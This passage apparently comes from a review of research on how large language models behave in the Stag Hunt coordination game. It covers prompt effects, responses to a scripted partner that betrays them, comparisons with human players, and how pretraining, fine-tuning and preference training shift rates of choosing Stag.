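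Researchers can also tell a model to be cautious. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) describes adding "You are risk averse" to the prompt, which should push a model towards Hare. The model's choices would then show how well it follows the instruction, but little about how it treats risk without it. The paper's risk index is also imprecise because it uses only 15 decisions. The paper treats a 10–5 split as a clear preference, but a player choosing at random would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

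Recognising the game could also affect a model's choice, because the model may have read that the Stag Hunt is about trust, or that Hare is the safe choice. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompts named the game, yet their mixed groups never cooperated without messages, so recognition doesn't guarantee that a model will choose Stag. Lorè and colleagues left out the name, but a model could still recognise the game. Their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also the usual numbers for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

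A better test would use the same payoffs with and without the game's name, swap the action labels, and add the same amount to every payoff. None of these changes affects the basin, so a player responding only to the incentives would choose Stag equally often in every version.

### After a partner breaks its word

Models differ more clearly after a betrayal. In another part of their experiment, El Mir and colleagues programmed one of the four players to send the word "stag" and then always choose Hare. The other three could never succeed in hunting a stag, so each lost 3 points every time it chose Stag instead of Hare. These three players chose Stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second.

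In the original set of models, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to Hare in all 32 trials in which they could be betrayed. Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. After four failed rounds, one Qwen player reasoned that the cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players" and chose Stag again. In contrast, people in Blonski's repeated dilemma almost completely stopped cooperating with a program that always defected. A simple reinforcement learner would also learn to choose Hare, because Stag would keep earning nothing.

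GPT-4o sometimes chose Hare before anyone had betrayed it. In one trial, every player had sent some version of "stag", but GPT-4o's output cited differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty. After a betrayal, it switched permanently to Hare in every relevant trial with four players, but in only 10 of 27 with five or six.

These results come from 20 trials per condition, with the models set to respond almost identically to the same prompt. Many trials were therefore near-repeats, so the percentages are less certain than they would be from 20 independent games.

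### Newer models

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each group consisted of copies of one model. Successful stag hunters earned 4, unsuccessful ones earned nothing, and hare hunters always earned 2. With two players, these payoffs give a basin of 0.5.

In the main version, Stag paid off only if at least three of the five players chose it. Stag is the better choice when each of the other four is more than about 39% likely to choose it, so the basin, measured per partner, is about 0.61. Players also moved in turn and could see earlier choices, which made Stag even safer.

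The researchers secretly reversed some players' choices before the others saw them. With one player's choices reversed, enough players originally chose Stag for the hunt to succeed in 97% of rounds. With four players' choices reversed, this figure was still 78%, although the hunt succeeded only 12% of the time. These models were therefore willing to choose Stag even when the choices they saw were misleading, but the game was fairly easy. None of the experiments here used the strongest models available in late 2026.

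### Models beside people

Dvorak's experiment gives the clearest comparison in a single Stag Hunt. ChatGPT always chose Stag, and about three-quarters of people did when their partner was human.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, also found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people, and behaved more like one another than people did. Their tests included a repeated Stag Hunt and the minimum-effort game. The prompts labelled the actions F and J to avoid suggesting which was cooperative, but told the models to act as human players. The results may therefore partly reflect the models' predictions of how people behave.

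Their score also measures payoffs instead of Stag choices, so a pair that never cooperates can get a high score. It compares what players earned with the lowest and highest possible payoffs. In the medium-risk game with g = −6, for example, the pair's total ranges from −5 to 4. If both players choose Hare, their total is 2, so a pair that always did this would score 7/9, or 78%.

A review of fifteen studies, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people. But according to the review, a study that included the Stag Hunt had no human participants. The review also reports that models did worse than people in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Greater cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore weak evidence that models coordinate better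 than people.

### Which way does further training push them?

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of language models at three stages of training. In its version of the Stag Hunt, players either joined a project or took a sure payoff of, say, 1. If enough players joined, each player who joined earned 1 + λ; otherwise, they earned nothing. Joining therefore has the higher expected payoff when the chance that enough others join is above a threshold of 1/(1 + λ), and the basin is λ/(1 + λ).

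Copies of each model played together for 200 rounds and could see up to the last 40. The table shows how often they chose Stag on average.

| λ | Basin of Stag | Trained only to predict text | After training on example answers | After preference or reinforcement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.286 | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 85.7% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 86.8% | 71.5% | 70.4% |
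| 0.05 | 0.048 | 87.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Before further training, the models chose Stag equally often whatever the risk, so they probably weren't weighing the payoffs much. Training on example answers lowered the average rate of Stag choices by about 10 percentage points and made the models more responsive to the reward for cooperating. The last stage of training raised the average by less than 2 points in this game, but lowered cooperation in several of the paper's other games.

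This is an imperfect test of reinforcement learning, because only some model families used it in the last stage of training. Others used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without trial and error. Developers also weren't training these models to play the Stag Hunt.

At every stage, the models chose Stag much more often than people or DQN agents did at similar basins. With a basin of 0.091, only 9% of people in the 16-game experiment ended up choosing Stag. But those people kept changing partners, while the models stayed together and their prompts gave a 99% chance of another round. People who stayed in a small group also chose Stag about 90% of the time in risky games.

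Experience can make a language model more pessimistic without changing its parameters. Across six games, showing models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point before they had further training, 8 points after they were trained on examples and 11 points after the last training stage. Madmoun and Lahlou found a similar effect when players' prompts included lessons that another model had written from earlier games. Many of these lessons came from short Prisoner's Dilemmas and recommended early defection. Players who read them earned 27% less in a later public goods game than players with no earlier games, even though cooperation could have been profitable there.

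The most direct evidence on reinforcement learning comes from the opponent-shaping experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues. Pairs of ordinary learners nearly always ended up both choosing Hare, while pairs with a shaper always ended up both choosing Stag. Reinforcement learning can therefore move language models toward either Stag or Hare, depending on how each partner learns.
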